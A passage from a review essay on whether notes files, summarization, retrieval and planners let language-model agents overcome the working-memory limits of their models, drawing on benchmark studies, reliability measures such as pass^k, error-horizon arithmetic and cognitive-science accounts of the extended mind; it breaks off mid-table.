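# Do external memory and scaffolding free AI agents from the cognitive limits of the underlying model?

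## The question and the parts of a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model together with a program that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Engineers call that program the scaffold, or harness. It builds the text the model reads (the prompt), runs the tools the model requests, stores notes and controls when to retry or stop. A bare model has no scaffold and answers from its prompt alone.

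In controlled tests, language models without external tools lose track of changing values after a few updates. Their limits resemble those of human working memory, the small store in which people hold and update information during a task. Agents that run on the same models keep notes, summarize their own history, look up old records and follow written plans, and they finish long jobs. Researchers disagree about whether these tools remove the model's limits or leave them in place. If the limits remain, testing the model alone helps predict where the agent will fail. Otherwise, such tests are of little use for predicting the agent's performance.

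*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ledger-QA, a test built from simulated chats in which a user reports purchases, such as 75 for the internet bill one day and 25.50 for a taxi two months later. The questions come at the end, and many require a figure that appears nowhere in the chats, such as total spending on dining from January to March. The longest histories run to 500 sessions and about 406,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. A bare model receives the history in its prompt, with the oldest part cut if it doesn't all fit, and has to find and add up every relevant purchase in one go. The agent version reads one session at a time, before any question arrives, and keeps a file of titled entries that it can add, update or delete. It then consults the file to answer the questions.

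The notes helped, but accuracy was still poor. On 500 sessions, the agent answered 25% of the questions correctly, against 11.5% for the best rival design in the comparison. It used a small model of four billion parameters, specially trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues examined its 57 wrong answers on 50-session histories by hand and traced 37 to the notes and 20 to reasoning at question time. In one case, the agent should have recorded two shopping expenses from the same day, 145.50 and 25.99, as a total of 171.49. It wrote 166.49 instead. The file preserved that wrong total, and later answers that drew on it were wrong.

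### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the machine it is running on and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to print the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

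In Codex, each call to the model is stateless, so the scaffold must resend any information from earlier steps that the model needs. The text it sends keeps growing because every command and output is added to it. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to exceed the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can handle in one call. Scaffolds usually address this with external memory, storing information outside the window and reading it back in when the agent needs it.

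### Four tools and what they leave to the model

A notes file is the simplest kind of external memory. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tests a version in which the model can call a function to save a short note, and the scaffold pastes the saved notes into the prompt at every later step. Coding agents often use more elaborate memory. A write-up of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) describes a scaffold that contains a list of features to build, a progress file, a version history, a start-up script and flags that record which features pass their tests.

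Such a file stores information for the model, so a value from step 10 is still there, unaltered, at step 300. The model still has to choose what to note, work out the right value, replace it when it changes and act on what it reads. Models don't always manage that last step. In experiments from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), agents kept a ledger of finished steps but occasionally repeated a step anyway. This happened only 48 times in 256 runs, but in at least 44 of those repeats, the ledger already listed the step as DONE.

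Summarizing, which engineers also call compaction, shortens a growing prompt. When a conversation in Codex passes a set number of tokens, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter substitute. In early versions, according to Bolin, the model wrote a summary on request. Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a milder measure that removes old tool outputs the agent could fetch again but keeps a record that the call took place. A more drastic measure, the context reset, starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff document from the previous agent.

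All of these free up space, so the agent can keep working after the window would otherwise have filled. The difficulty then lies in choosing what to keep, because the model has to judge, when it summarizes, which details will matter a hundred steps later. Any detail it omits is lost unless the scaffold has stored the original. *ActiveMem* (2026) describes the typical loss as procedural, meaning that the summary records what happened but not how the agent did it.

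In retrieval, the scaffold stores the original text of past messages or documents in a database, and a search brings a few of them back into the prompt. A common method turns each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and returns the handful closest to the current query. The comparison with computer memory that runs through this literature goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls this system, which later became the Letta platform, the foundational work of its kind. *MemGPT* likens the context window to a computer's main memory and the database to its disk. An operating system gives programs the impression of more memory than the machine has by moving data between the two, and MemGPT does the same with text. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window,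 the scaffold inserts a warning, and the model can save what seems important. At 100%, the scaffold removes a batch of the oldest messages, adds their content to a running summary and keeps the full text in searchable storage.

The analogy fails on retrieval. When a program needs data that is on the disk, the operating system fetches it automatically, but in MemGPT the model has to request it. The retrieval system stores records and runs the search, while the model must still infer that a relevant record may exist, write a query that finds it and combine the results. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent that never searches because nothing in its prompt points to the record. Such failures usually produce no error message, and the agent carries on.

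The remaining tool is a planner, which describes the work before an executor does it. The planner and executor are often the same model with different instructions. An engineer at Anthropic built a scaffold in which a planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the software one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported bugs. The three components communicated through files. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games into a specification with 16 features in ten stages.

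With a written plan, the executor does not have to keep track of the goal and the order of the work, but the plan itself may still be bad. The engineer told the planner to avoid technical detail, fearing that an early mistake there would spread into everything the generator built on it. The model also has to carry out each step and recognize when it is finished, so this scaffold had the generator and evaluator agree on what "done" meant before any code was written.

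### Task length, context window and persistent memory

Discussions of these tools easily confuse task length, the context window and persistent memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats length as a property of the task, the context window as a property of the model, and persistent memory as a property of the whole system. Length is the number of actions it takes to get from start to finish, and persistent memory means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

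Each of them can vary without the others. A scaffold can get a model with a small window through a thousand-step task if it summarizes often enough. A model with a large window has no persistent memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that remembers a user's diet has persistent memory, even though it may never be given a long task. In the bookkeeping example, a million-token window would hold even the longest history in full, but the model would still have to add up the purchases.

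Task length is ambiguous because many studies measure it by how long a person would need, and tasks that take a person equally long can take an agent different numbers of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing jobs that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes might take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming jobs that would take a person just as long took 15 to 25.

### Measuring reliability

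An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next run of the same task, since language models pick their words partly at random. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, therefore proposed a measure called pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. With k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

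$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

so that 6 successes in 8 runs give 15/28, or about 54%, for k = 2. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems where automatic tests can throw out the failures, and is of little comfort to a customer whose refund went to the wrong card.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks. The first has an 80% chance of solving each task, while the second always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Both average 80% on a single attempt. If each task is attempted eight times, the first agent would on average solve only about 17% of the tasks every time (0.8⁸), while the second would still solve 80%. Real agents fall somewhere between. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and about 25% in all eight. If its chance had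 been 61% on every task, it would have solved only about 2% in all eight, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "capability" for the success rate on a single attempt and "reliability" for success on every run. Measures of reliability also have to account for task length, since an agent may be consistent on five-minute tasks and erratic on two-hour ones. Khanal and colleagues plot pass^k against task length for this reason, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because errors can build up over its long dialogues.

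### Three versions of the decoupling claim

The decoupling claim is that tools make an agent's reliability depend less on the limits of its bare model. In the strong version, reliability doesn't depend on those limits at all, so two models that differ widely in how well they hold and update information, but are otherwise alike, should be equally reliable in the same scaffold. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) leans toward this view, observing that many of the largest gains in reliability come without any change to the underlying model.

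Their main argument, though, supports a more moderate version, in which reliability comes to depend on different abilities. They take it from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces recalling the items with the easier job of recognizing them, without enlarging the shopper's memory. The shopper still has to write the list and look at it. For an agent, the corresponding abilities would be judging what to record, noticing when to search and following a plan. A test of these abilities might predict the agent's reliability well even where a test of unaided memory did not.

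The sceptical view is that the same abilities matter as before. The wrong entry in the expense file fits this view fairly well. Keeping a running total is the kind of task that tests of bare models measure, and the agent still had to do it when writing its notes instead of when answering the question. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model plain sums of five numbers with no history to read, and it got about 25% right both before and after its training. A calculator might have prevented the error, but the agent had tools only for notes and searches. Even with a calculator, the model would still have to enter the right figures.

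### Causing failure and predicting it

Research on this topic addresses two questions, which need different kinds of study. The first is whether a limit of the bare model causes the agent's failures. To find out, researchers have to intervene by supplying notes, removing them or correcting a wrong entry, and then see whether the failures stop. The second is whether a test of the bare model predicts how well the agent will do. Researchers can answer this without intervening, by scoring many models both bare and inside a scaffold and checking whether the models that do well in one condition also do well in the other.

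The answers can differ. Packer and colleagues asked models about things said in earlier chat sessions, giving them either a lossy summary of those sessions or MemGPT's search over the full record. With search, the share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 66.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 35.3% to 93.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, and from 32.1% to 92.5% for GPT-4. Lack of access to the record had clearly caused most of the two GPT-4 models' failures, because access removed them. But the scores without search did not predict the scores with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from the highest score to the lowest, more than 25 points behind the other two. Three models are very few, though, and their scores without search were within seven points of each other. Those scores may also have depended more on what the summary left out than on the models' abilities.

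One trait can also predict another without causing it. Children with bigger feet read better because both foot size and reading ability increase with age. Similarly, larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so a memory test might predict an agent's success even if no agent ever failed because it lacked memory.

Causes can also change from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tended to finish its work too early as its context window filled, and the Anthropic engineer found that context resets fixed this but summarizing alone did not. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, and the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says more generally that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

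## Arguments for and against the claim that offloading removes a limit

The decoupling claim rests partly on an argument about how the tests and the tools work, which needs no data on agents. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests of working memory measure how well a model holds and updates information without writing it down.
2. An agent writes its information down, in notes, plans and files.
3. So the agent does not use the ability that the tests measure.
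4. So a model's score on the tests has no bearing on how reliable the agent will be.

All four lines have problems, though how serious they are depends on the test and on the tool.

### What the tests measure

Some tests of models without scaffolding already keep the task's current state in writing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, added its number to a running total and replied with the new total. The model did not need to store the total internally, because its previous reply was still in the conversation. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. These models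 had to answer immediately, and models that reason in writing before they answer stay accurate for much longer.

The researchers also tested looking up and adding separately, and the models were far more accurate at either one than at the combined task. The difficulty came from doing both repeatedly, each time building on an earlier result. An agent that reads a balance from a file, adds a payment and writes the new balance back does much the same thing.

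The premise fits better where a model reads a long series of changes to a value and has to give the final one in one go. Even there, the changes stay in the prompt. The model lacks a written record of the current value, which a notes file would supply if the model updated it correctly.

### What the agent writes down

A scaffold can log every command and output without the model's help, but a log of 300 outputs doesn't give the current state of the work. Someone or something has to identify which outputs changed a value that matters, and in most scaffolds the model does this. Suppose a customer mentions in passing that she has moved house. If the model doesn't identify this as a change to the delivery address, the old address stays in the notes, and later searches won't find the new one.

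People face a similar decision about what to write down. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, describes research on "intention offloading", the use of calendars and phone alerts to remember things to do later. Psychologists study how well these aids work and how people's opinions of their own memory affect how they use them. For example, someone who is too confident of remembering an appointment may never set an alarm.

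Zhou and colleagues list several ways in which stored notes fail an agent. Some notes describe a situation that has since changed. Others are too general to include the detail the next decision needs, or so detailed that it is hard to find. Notes may also contradict one another or contain false information that someone planted. The review treats all of these as faults in the design of the memory. When the model writes the notes, though, many of these are also faults in its judgment of what to keep and when to replace it.

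### Does a notebook replace memory?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who write things down have extended their minds or only made their tasks easier. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape in their imagination but about 300 to rotate it on the screen, including the time to select the button, so they rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

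Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

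The example works only because Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts what he reads. Agents don't always meet these conditions. The agents that repeated steps their own ledger listed as DONE had the information in front of them but did not act on it.

Clark and Chalmers also consider an objection that bears directly on tests of bare models. On this view, which they call the Naked Mind, true cognition consists of the resources a person can bring to any task, regardless of their surroundings. A notebook is an optional extra because it is so easy to lose. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this view and agree that the brain is worth studying in its own right. They reply that a tool that is reliably available when needed has as good a claim to be part of the mind as a memory, which can also fail.

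If they are right, anyone who wants to know how an agent will perform should test its model and notes together. The model's limits may still matter, though. Clark and Chalmers point out that taking away the external part lowers competence, just as removing part of the brain would, so the whole depends on both parts. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He sincerely believes the wrong address and walks to the wrong place. The agent with the wrong total in its expense file was in the same position.

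Norman's account of tools is more modest and probably closer to how agents work. He wrote in *The Power of Representation* that "the power of the unaided mind is highly overrated," and he credited human intelligence largely to the aids people invent. But he argued that these aids help by changing the task. A map, for instance, lets a traveler see spatial relations that would otherwise have to be remembered or worked out. Giardino reports that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins held that a shopping list calls on a different set of skills.

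This supports the third line of the argument, since a person with a list may hardly use unaided recall. It also weakens the fourth, because the different skills still belong to the shopper, and some shoppers are better at them than others.

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) studied memory in an airline cockpit, which involves what the pilots remember, what they say to each other and the objects they handle. They concluded that even a complete theory of individual memory would not be enough to explain how the cockpit's memory works. The same is very likely true of agents, which is a good reason not to predict an agent's reliability from a memory test alone. But such a test may still be a useful predictor, because one part's error can affect the whole system, as when a pilot misreads an instrument and misleads the rest of the crew.

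Zhou and colleagues expect the division of work between model and scaffold to keep shifting. The scaffold has less to check when the model reliably produces well-formed output, but a more elaborate scaffold places new demands on the model, which must follow set formats, work within permission checks and handle instructions that arrive in stages.

### When an index takes a demand away

Some tools remove a demand almost entirely. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) proves a result of this kind about searching. In its mathematical model, an agent has a store of *N* pages and can read only one at a time because its context window is limited. If the agent knows nothing about the order of the pages, it has to read (*N* + 1)/2 of them on average to find the one it wants, and all *N* in the worst case.

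An index changes this. Each index page lists the ranges of names that other pages cover, and a large index has an index of its own, much as a library catalog leads to a shelf and the labels on the shelf lead to a book. If every index page points to *b* others, the agent needs at most

$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a million pages and *b* = 100, that is four reads instead of about 500,000. The gap widens during long tasks. If an agent adds a page at every step and searches the store at every step, the total number of reads over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T*² without an index, and only in proportion to *T* log *T* with one.

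The theorem is about how much work it takes to find information, although the paper's subtitle refers to "reasoning capacity". It assumes that a good index already exists and that the model makes every comparison correctly. An agent could find the right page in four reads and still add up its figures incorrectly.

Mainen's experiments show more about the limits of the model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to find the value that went with a given key in a store of random strings. With 500 items on 50 pages in random order, it typically read 21 pages. With an index, it read one. In a third version, the pages were sorted by key but had no index. A careful searcher can then open the middle page, rule out half the store and repeat, which finds any of 50 pages in about six reads. GPT-4o-mini lost track of the range it had narrowed down, reread pages and again needed 21 reads. GPT-5.4,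 a much stronger model from 2026, needed five reads to search the sorted pages.

In the sorted version, both models had the same complete, ordered store outside the context window. Searching it still required state tracking, because they had to keep track of the lower and upper ends of the remaining range as these changed. Using external memory had reintroduced the demand it was supposed to remove. The index then removed that demand, and both models typically needed a single read. Their accuracy still differed at this store size, with GPT-4o-mini answering correctly in 94% of the indexed trials and GPT-5.4 in all of them. Mainen attributes GPT-4o-mini's errors at this size to reaching the wrong page. In some larger stores, it reached the correct page but copied the wrong value from it.

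GPT-4o-mini failed differently when Mainen replaced the random strings with familiar content, one-sentence facts about English words, and gave the model a two-level index. With 200 facts in the store, accuracy fell to 27%. The model used up its 100,000-token budget in 22 of 30 trials, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts, so the index didn't help. Mainen attributes this to the model generating plausible answers from its training instead of looking them up. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got every answer right with the same 200 facts and a one-level index.

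Mainen recommends letting the model build the index, where understanding the content helps, and leaving the search to ordinary code. The model would still have to judge what to record, and the experiments don't show whether models can index their own work well.

### The scaffold as the controller of a feedback loop

A broader argument for decoupling comes from control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a feedback loop. At each step, the agent has a state, which includes its context and any stored memory. The scaffold selects part of that state to show the model, and the model chooses an action. The scaffold then carries out the action, filters the result and uses it to build the next state.

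In this picture the model is only a policy, a rule for choosing an action given what it sees. It never has the whole state in view. It keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the scaffold puts it into the prompt, and it can correct only those errors that reach it. The scaffold is the controller, and the authors credit it with three properties that decide whether a long task succeeds:

- Stability means that the agent, on average, gets no further from its goal from one step to the next.
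- Context drift is the loss of relevant information from the context window as the task goes on.
- Control lag is the number of steps between the detection of an error and the arrival of a correction at the model.

They accept that a better model makes fewer errors, but they argue that what happens after an error depends on the scaffold and does not improve with a better model.

Their own definition of stability makes this hard to accept. Writing *V*(*s*) for the distance between a state and the goal, they call a run stable if

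$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$$

The next state depends on the action, which the model produces, so a scaffold that is stable with one model may be unstable with another. Even a well-designed scaffold may fail if the model is too weak.

The controller also often relies on the model. The most elaborate scaffold in the paper's experiment summarizes older steps and includes a self-check at every step. If the model writes the summaries, as it did in early versions of Codex, context drift depends on what the model keeps. If the model checks its own work, it will not correct errors it fails to recognize. Control lag would not include these errors, because it is counted from detection.

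The argument holds for other parts of that scaffold, which depend little on the model's judgment. The scaffold retries a command after a timeout, finds old steps by matching words and rejects an empty answer. In the experiment, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice among three similar models, but the models' scores were furthest apart with the most elaborate scaffold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking and recovery can reveal differences between models that don't appear with simpler scaffolds.

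### How small error rates limit long tasks

A simple formula shows how much notes could help and what would then hold the agent back. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. The chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *pᵗ*. To find the horizon at a success rate *s*, set *pᵗ* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

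$$t \ln p = \ln s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues round the result up, so the horizon is the first step at which the chance of an error-free run is below *s*. When *p* is close to 1 and *s* is 0.5, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

In an invented example, a bare model tracks a changing value and gets each step right 95% of the time. Its horizon, the number of steps at which its chance of having made no errors falls below half, is 14 (ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5, rounded up). With a notes file, a step succeeds if the model writes the right note, finds it when needed and uses it correctly. If each of these works 99.5% of the time, the chance of getting a step right is 0.995³, or about 98.5%, and the horizon rises to 47 steps.

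The notes have more than tripled the horizon. The limit is now set by how well the model can write, find and use notes, and its ability to hold a value unaided no longer matters. This numerical example illustrates the moderate version of the decoupling claim.

The gain is easily lost, however. If writing, finding and using notes are equally reliable, each has to work more than about 98.3% of the time (the cube root of 0.95) before the notes help at all. The example also assumes that notes prevent all of the bare model's errors. Suppose instead that the bare model loses the old value in about 2% of steps and miscalculates the new one in 3%. Notes prevent only the lost values, so the model still gets the calculation right just 97% of the time and the horizon barely grows. The table compares these invented cases.

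| Invented case | Success per step | Horizon at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.950 | 14 |
| Notes, with writing, finding and using each at 99.5% | 0.985 | 47 |
| The same notes, but using them works only 97% of the time | 0.960 | 18 |
| The same notes at 99.5%, but the model must also calculate each new value, at 97% | 0.956 | 16 |

The last row is close to the sceptical view. A calculator would bring the horizon back toward 47 if the model entered the right figures.

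Real agents don't fit the formula's assumptions. Their error rate per step tends to rise as a task goes on, which shortens the horizon, but they sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which lengthens it. If the bare model in the example had a check that caught four out of five errors, raised no false alarms and allowed one retry, its success rate per step would rise from 0.95 to 0.988 and its horizon from 14 to 58, a larger gain than the notes achieved. This gain doesn't depend on the model's judgment if the check is an automatic test of the finished work, but if the model has to do the checking, its skill at spotting errors becomes another limit.

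### Can an unused ability still predict success?

The argument's conclusion would fail even if notes removed all need for the tested ability, because a score can predict success without measuring its cause. Children with bigger feet tend to read better, for example, because they tend to be older. In most agents, the same model writes, finds and uses the notes, and models that are better at all three probably also score higher on tests of unaided memory.

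Zhou and colleagues propose testing directly how much of an agent's ability lies outside the model by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping the model inside it. If reliability stayed the same across models of very different quality, the result would support the strong version of decoupling. A change in reliability would show that the model matters, but not which of its abilities is responsible. To find that out, researchers would need models that differ in working memory but are otherwise about equally capable, and such models are hard to find.

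Conversely, a test can fail to predict an agent's success even when it measures the ability that limits the agent. In a test of 100 separate steps, a model that gets 99% of single steps right would make about one error, and a model that gets 99.9% right would probably make none, so their scores would look nearly the same. Under the simple formula, however, their horizons are 69 and 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues saw something like this in their running-total task, where larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones that were almost as accurate on the first turn. A weak link between test scores and agent reliability is therefore poor evidence for decoupling unless the test is long or hard enough to separate the models.

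## Working-memory tests of bare models, with and without written steps

Psychologists measure working memory with short, artificial tasks, and since 2023 researchers have given many of the same tasks to language models. A popular one is the n-back task, in which a player sees letters one at a time and decides whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of G, V, G is a match. The player has to keep the last *n* letters in mind and update them with every new letter. Most people do much worse at 3-back than at 1-back.

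Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of these levels. They scored it with d′, which rises with the share of real matches reported and falls with the share of non-matches reported as matches. At 3-back, d′ dropped to about 1, their chosen threshold for a capacity limit, and they concluded that the model's limit was similar to a human's.

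Part of this decline occurred because some models were doing the wrong task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, required models to name the earlier letter as well as judge the match, which showed which letters each model was comparing. Under 2-back instructions, the weakest models compared each letter with the one just before it, in effect doing the 1-back task. One of them, Qwen 1.5 14B, never got two answers in a row right in ten practice rounds with feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and other mid-performing models began correctly but drifted toward the wrong task as their errors accumulated in the conversation. The strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back. Worked examples from the easier levels raised its 10-back score to 72%.

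A low n-back score can therefore mean that a model misinterpreted the instructions or stopped following them. The task also requires less memory from a model than from a person, because the earlier letters are still in the conversation.

### Storage and control

Other tests separate holding information from working with it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a wider set of tasks to six open models from 2024. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Repeating digits in reverse was harder. People typically manage about five digits this way, while with 15 digits Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% and Qwen2-7B scored zero.

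The models did worse than people on tasks that required them to ignore information or revise a rule. In the flanker task, the player responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores its neighbors. When the neighbors pointed to the opposite response, the models were right 40 to 60% of the time, against 93 to 96% for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player works out a sorting rule, such as matching cards by color, from feedback on each choice, and the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults sort about 77% of the cards correctly. Given the instructions people receive, the six models sorted between 12% and 32% correctly. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that reasons in writing before it answers scored 91% on the conflicting letter rows, up from 47%, but it was no better at sorting cards.

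Newer models have caught up on card sorting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and let them reason first. The models did better on card sorting than on the other two tasks. Strong models can still fail tests of control, though. Neuroscience News describes an experiment with the Stroop task, in which the player names the color a word appears in and ignores its meaning. GPT-4o got 91% right on very short lists and 15% on lists of 40 words. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed almost completely on long lists.

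Haznitrama and colleagues also used a search game. Tokens are hidden in boxes, and the player opens one box at a time. Once found, a token moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. A good player avoids boxes that cannot contain a token. The researchers gave the models a full list of their past moves at every turn, so the models didn't have to remember the moves, only work out what they implied. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without the list and 0.98 with it. The best models matched people when the game was in text, but several scored close to zero on the hard version in pictures, even with the list. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they already have.

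Some of those failures came from misreading the picture, since weaker models often named boxes that didn't exist. Stronger models mostly made other errors, such as reopening a box they had just found empty.

The researchers then added automatic notes that restated the current situation at every turn. On average, the notes did not significantly change scores on the search game. This is consistent with storage not being the obstacle, but the evidence is weak because some models had little room to improve. GPT-5, for instance, already scored 0.99 on one version with both pictures and text.

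### Values that have been overwritten

Agents often need the current value of something that has changed many times. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether models can report such a value when no arithmetic is involved. In their example, a patient's blood pressure is 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, so the current value is 125. In their main experiment, the text updated each of 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, between 3 and 400 times, with the updates to different categories mixed together. The model then had to report the last value in every category.

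Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 updates, the largest models still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero. Most wrong answers were outdated values. As the number of updates grew, these errors shifted from values just before the correct one to values much earlier in the list. In the hardest cases, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

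Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of new. To check that the models weren't just failing on long texts, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46. The longer answer may have made the task somewhat harder, but input length cannot explain the difference. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the size of the context window had no significant effect. Telling a model to forget the earlier values barely helped.

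Replacing old values in an agent's notes with new ones would remove the interference, but adding new values below the old ones, as in a log, would recreate it.

### Do the tests measure one ability?

If working memory were a single ability in models, those that did well on one test of it should do well on others. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by giving 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Scores on digit span and n-back correlated at 0.32 across 345 people, but at only 0.08 across the models.

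They then looked for patterns across all the scores. The strongest, a weighted combination of all 13 tasks, accounted for 39% of the variation between models, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (a correlation of 0.80). Grouping tasks by the ability they are supposed to measure added little. When the researchers predicted the scores of a model family they had left out, using the other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3%, with an uncertainty range from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well. In simulated data with groups as distinct as those seen in humans, hardly any random groupings did.

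In the 2-back task, the models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues tested no commercial models, and many of the models they did test were small, so the pattern may differ among the strongest ones. Still, a low score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on another, even when psychologists would class both as tests of working memory.

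### A test of running totals

Many of the values an agent tracks, such as a bank balance or warehouse stock, change by an amount, so the new value depends on the old one. In *WMIP*, the same lead researchers test models on changes of this kind (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A program generates puzzles about three people who each start with between 5 and 20 points. Each puzzle then gives a numbered list of changes, in which people gain points, lose them or give them to each other, and the model has to give one person's final total.

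In one puzzle, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each and James with 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then another 3, leaving him with 12.

The main test has 60 puzzles with three, five or seven changes. Models are instructed to reply with the final number only. Replies are limited to 16 tokens and score nothing if they contain more than one whole number, which leaves little room for written steps. The 18 models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all ran without a reasoning mode.

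The models solved 84.9% of puzzles with a single change and 31.7% of those on the main test, where every model did worse. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100, and with 50 or more changes, no model solved more than 2 out of 20 puzzles. The failures on the longest lists were mostly wrong answers rather than formatting errors. Of 360 replies to puzzles with 100 changes, 329 contained exactly one number, and 326 of those were wrong.

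Hou and colleagues also compared puzzles of the same length and layout that differed in whose points changed. When the changes affected the people in the question, models answered between 23% and 29% correctly, depending on how many people they had to report. When the changes affected only others, so that the right answer was the starting value, models answered between 38% and 52% correctly. Llama 3.3 70B answered 4 of 60 correctly in the first case and 53 of 60 in the second. The extra errors came from having to apply the changes, since the lists were equally long in both cases.

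Replacing a value was much easier than adjusting it. When each change assigned someone a new color, place or status, accuracy was 90.0% over the same three to seven changes. The comparison isn't exact, because these answers were words from a small set. But it agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that looking up and adding are each easier than doing both repeatedly. Failures from old values interfering, like those Wang and Sun saw, seem to occur only after far more updates.

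A model can solve the puzzles without following the whole situation. Gains and losses give the same total in any order, so a model can pick out the changes to Leo and add them up at the end. The full list also stays in view, although the prompt tells the model it can't refer back to the starting values. The final answer doesn't show which method a model used.

### Cut-off replies and written steps

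Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 90 single-change puzzles right but scored 0 out of 60 on the main test, where every reply hit the 16-token limit. It had been writing out intermediate numbers despite the instruction. When Hou and colleagues used the same prompt but raised the limit to 512 tokens and graded the last number in each reply, it scored 60 out of 60.

In another version, also with 512 tokens, they told the model to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 60 for some of the models.

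| Model | Strict rules | Same prompt, longer limit, last number counts | Steps requested |
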